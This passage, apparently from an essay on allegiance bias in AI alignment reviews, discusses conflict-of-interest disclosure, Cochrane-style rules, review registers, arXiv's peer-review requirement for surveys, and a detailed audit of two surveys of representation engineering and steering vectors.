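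A declaration of interests doesn't remove a bias, but it lets readers allow for one if the form asks about the right interests. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts surveys, asks authors about funding and competing interests. According to TMLR's guidelines for authors, reviewers learn the answers only after the decision. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* also treat family members, doctoral supervisors, and colleagues or collaborators from the past three years as conflicts, which keeps these people from judging the paper. The rules don't cover attachment to a method, so the inventor of a rival technique has no conflict unless she has such a tie to an author.

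Authors could disclose an intellectual stake in one sentence that names their own techniques and the sections that discuss them. Nathan Lambert's biography in his book on RLHF comes close. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, note on the first page that their survey does not reflect the views of Amazon Web Services or Perplexity, where two of them work. The note does not mention Wisent AI, where the lead author and one other work, so readers have to find out for themselves whether that company sells the technique under review. In psychotherapy, Lieb and colleagues found undisclosed allegiances in 15 reviews, so readers can't rely on authors to volunteer them. None of the medical studies described earlier tested whether disclosure changes what readers believe.

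Cochrane goes further than disclosure by barring review authors who ran a trial from deciding whether the review includes it, extracting its data or judging its risk of bias. This takes the most sensitive decisions away from the person with the strongest interest in them, but it doesn't stop the same author from marking down a trial of a competing treatment. The benefit is plausible but hard to measure, because Cochrane reviews differ from others in many ways. Alignment reviewers could adopt the rule with little extra work. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) lists what was extracted from each paper but not who extracted it, although one of the survey's authors, Daniel Tan, had led one of the studies under review.

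### Protocols, registers and mixed teams

Reviewers often depart from their protocols, as most of the Cochrane teams described earlier did, but a dated protocol at least lets readers see the change and ask why.

Wehner and colleagues describe their search well. They followed citations forward from three early papers, searched for fixed combinations of terms, and applied five inclusion criteria to papers published up to 31 August 2024. But they mention no protocol, and they settled their categories only after a first reading of the literature. They also added many later papers without promising complete coverage. An author's preferences can most influence this kind of selection, because no rule determines which recent papers are included.

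A public register lists every study in a review with the labels that the reviewers gave it, so a reader can dispute one label without redoing the whole review. In their register, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe each study $s$ as

$$T(s)=(D_s,O_s,F_s;Z_s),$$

where $D_s$ is the dictionary design, $O_s$ the use of the features and $F_s$ the language task. $Z_s$ holds the details that often explain why two studies disagree, such as the model, the layer, the training data, and how the researchers chose and edited features. The register is available through an anonymous link, which suits blind peer review but is a poor permanent address. There is no direct evidence that registers make reviews more accurate, though they do make errors easier to find.

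Mixed author teams have had uneven results. Having Arthur Conmy as a coauthor probably helped Sharkey and colleagues describe his unlearning study correctly, but neither he nor Neel Nanda got their own negative results on SAEs into the review. A stronger safeguard is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. For a review, they could agree on a list of disputed studies that the text must discuss. None of the alignment reviews compared in earlier sections used this method.

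### Peer review

On 31 October 2025 arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before formal publication, changed its rules for computer science. Review articles and position papers must now be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to the site (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it, according to the news site The Decoder. Moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, which quotes arXiv's complaint that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that many of the submitted reviews were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

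The rule should keep out careless surveys, but it wasn't designed to reduce allegiance and may have little effect on it. It also delays surveys, which matters because the main negative results in the field can be only a few months old. A company can still publish a review on its own website, but an independent critic loses a well-known place to post one early.

At TMLR, at least three reviewers assess each paper, and the journal publishes their reports, so readers can see whether anyone asked about a missing result. The journal accepts a paper if evidence supports its claims and some of the journal's audience would be interested. A survey that describes one technique accurately but leaves out a rival technique could meet both conditions. TMLR separately awards a Survey Certification to exceptionally thorough or insightful surveys. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review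 by Leonard Bereska and Stratis Gavves, received one.

TMLR also hides authors' names from reviewers. This protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it makes it harder for reviewers to tell when a survey favours its authors' own method. Readers can check this more easily because they see the names.

A new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research may bring more specialist knowledge to reviewing. *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* describes a board of eight senior editors at launch, who usually recruit another editor to lead the review of each manuscript. Specialists are more likely to know about a negative result that exists only as a forum post, but in a small field they are also more likely to have worked with the authors or to share their views.

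### Five checks on a survey of representation engineering

The most common tool of representation engineering is the steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often calculate it by difference in means. A reader can get quite different impressions of the survey by Wehner and colleagues, which covers more than 100 studies, depending on which of five checks they use.

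A reader can first check what a review's authors have themselves written about the method. Tan was joint first author of a critical study of steering vectors. David Krueger, another of the survey's authors, had co-written a forum post called *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*, as well as a comparison of two steering approaches and a study of steering functions on a toy task. The survey cites all of these, and none of them introduces a leading steering method. By this test, the survey's authors are regular users of steering methods who have also criticized them. They have little reason to promote a particular technique, but they could overstate the faults they documented themselves.

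A reader can then collect several negative results that predate the survey, using a different source, and check which ones the survey cites. Three suitable examples are Tan's study from July 2024, the unlearning paper by Farrell and colleagues from October 2024, and AxBench from January 2025. Wehner and colleagues cite all three and present them as unfavourable. They also mention two teams that failed to reproduce the steering of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and a third that could not steer deception. The survey does well on this check, and better than several of the SAE reviews did on the same kind of test.

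The survey's counts look much more favorable than its discussion. For the seven most popular targets, such as truthfulness and toxicity, Wehner and colleagues counted 83 successful experiments and two failures. They warn that researchers are less likely to publish failures. They also define success as a significant improvement over the unsteered model in the measure of the concept. This definition hides some of what Tan's group found. If a vector improves 70 answers out of 100 by one point and worsens the other 30 by one point, the average improves by 0.4 points. With enough answers, that would count as a success, but few developers would want to rely on the vector.

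The third check is to follow a cited result to its source. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that for some concepts, accidental biases contribute substantially to how well steering works on each input. The vectors often worked on new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes to the wording. Wehner and colleagues cite this paper for the finding that steering becomes less effective when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) changes between training and testing. They leave out that the vectors often generalized well, so their summary is slightly harsher than the original. They also cite it for the claim that a successful edit doesn't show where a model stores a concept. This looks like a mistake, since elsewhere they credit that criticism to Zihao Wang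 and Victor Veitch.

A second citation to Krueger's work was impossible to check at the time, because the study was still forthcoming. Wehner and colleagues cite it as evidence that steering fails for some concepts because the differences between positive and negative examples are inconsistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which has almost the same title as the forthcoming study, tests that idea. For example pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $v$ be the steering vector, the average of these differences over $n$ pairs. The consistency of the pairs is

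$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i,v).$$

This equals 1 if every difference points the same way. It equals $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for 100 pairs, if the differences are equally long but at right angles to one another, and the vector then represents no single pair well. Steering worked better where consistency was higher and where the positive and negative activations formed clearly separate groups. These are correlations, so the survey's "because" was a little too strong.

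The survey's account of AxBench has clearer errors. Wehner and colleagues write that prompting was better than representation engineering at both detecting and steering concepts. Prompting was better at steering, but difference in means detected concepts slightly more accurately. They also write that SAEs did better than probes at both tasks, although probes were better at detection. The first mistake makes the technique under review look worse and the second has little to do with it, so careless reading explains them better than allegiance does.

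They also call AxBench an "unbiased" comparison when they cite it as evidence that optimizing for desired outputs works better than reading a direction from examples. LoReFT, which they classify as an output-optimization method, did very well at steering in AxBench. LoReFT's seven inventors wrote AxBench with one other person, so the comparison isn't neutral, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

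### The baseline and the conclusion

The fourth check is whether a paper compares its method with the strongest baseline. For controlling a model's output, that baseline is usually prompting, which anyone can try without access to the model's activations. Wehner and colleagues recorded whether each paper's method or prompting did better. They made the same comparison with fine-tuning and with decoding methods, which adjust the probabilities of the next word. Their "capabilities" columns show which approach did less damage to the model's general abilities.

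| Compared with | Control: better | Control: equal | Control: worse | Capabilities: better | Capabilities: equal | Capabilities: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Decoding methods | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Representation engineering beats all three in the reviewers' count, but the count gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one. The reviewers' published list of recorded details also doesn't include how carefully a team wrote its prompts. Most of the comparisons come from papers on representation engineering, and of 87 papers whose purpose the reviewers classified, 60 mainly aimed to improve the methods and only three to evaluate them. New methods tend to do better in their developers' papers than in neutral ones, as Buchka and colleagues found in bioinformatics, so a success rate of about 75% against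 prompting is weak evidence of an advantage.

The prompting figures don't quite match either. The table contains 25 comparisons, the text mentions 24 papers, and the appendix meant to identify them has 20 entries, including a duplicate. The appendix omits AxBench, in which prompting won at steering, and two of the three studies that the survey cites elsewhere as cases where prompting controlled truthfulness better. The table may still count these three studies, but if it doesn't, adding them would reduce the share of wins over prompting from 72% to 64%. A register with one row for each study would have shown which ones were counted.

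How the reviewers classified methods seems to matter less. They counted LoReFT and BiPO, which are both close to fine-tuning, as representation engineering. If both were counted as wins over fine-tuning, removing them from the 25 papers counted in the text would lower the success rate against fine-tuning only from 72% to 70%.

Finally, a reader can compare a review's conclusion with its limitations. Wehner and colleagues warn beside the table that their sources bias the results in favour of representation engineering. They don't repeat the warning in the conclusion, where they write that the technique "tends to be more effective" than the alternatives and does less damage to the quality of the text. The claim about quality rests on only seven comparisons with prompting, and they found that only 35% of papers reported changes in a model's capabilities. They do mention problems with reliability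 and long texts in the conclusion, and call for more rigorous comparisons, but someone who read only that section would still come away with too much confidence in the technique.

These results suggest that the survey is a useful guide to the weaknesses of steering and to the relevant papers, but that its overall comparison with prompting is unproven. The authors' record of criticism was a good sign that they would cover negative results, but it did not prevent mistakes in the summaries or an overconfident conclusion.

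### The same method in another survey

Bartoszcze and colleagues published their survey of representation engineering in February 2025. They describe the field as having "high empirical validation for its techniques", but they also discuss its faults, despite an affiliation with a company that may have an interest in the technique. For example, a vector meant to make a model truthful might only make it write simple sentences if the truthful examples happened to be simple. Stronger steering can also make a model incoherent.

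The two surveys differ more in how they treat developers' claims. BiPO adjusts a steering vector until the model becomes more likely to give preferred answers, instead of calculating it directly from examples. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that BiPO outperformed simpler steering on every personalization task its developers tried, and that users can combine several of its vectors without reducing the model's general capabilities. Wehner and colleagues cite the BiPO paper among several whose authors claim that their output-based method beats methods that calculate a vector from examples. They add that evidence for the opposite view is probably missing because developers of example-based methods did not run the comparison.
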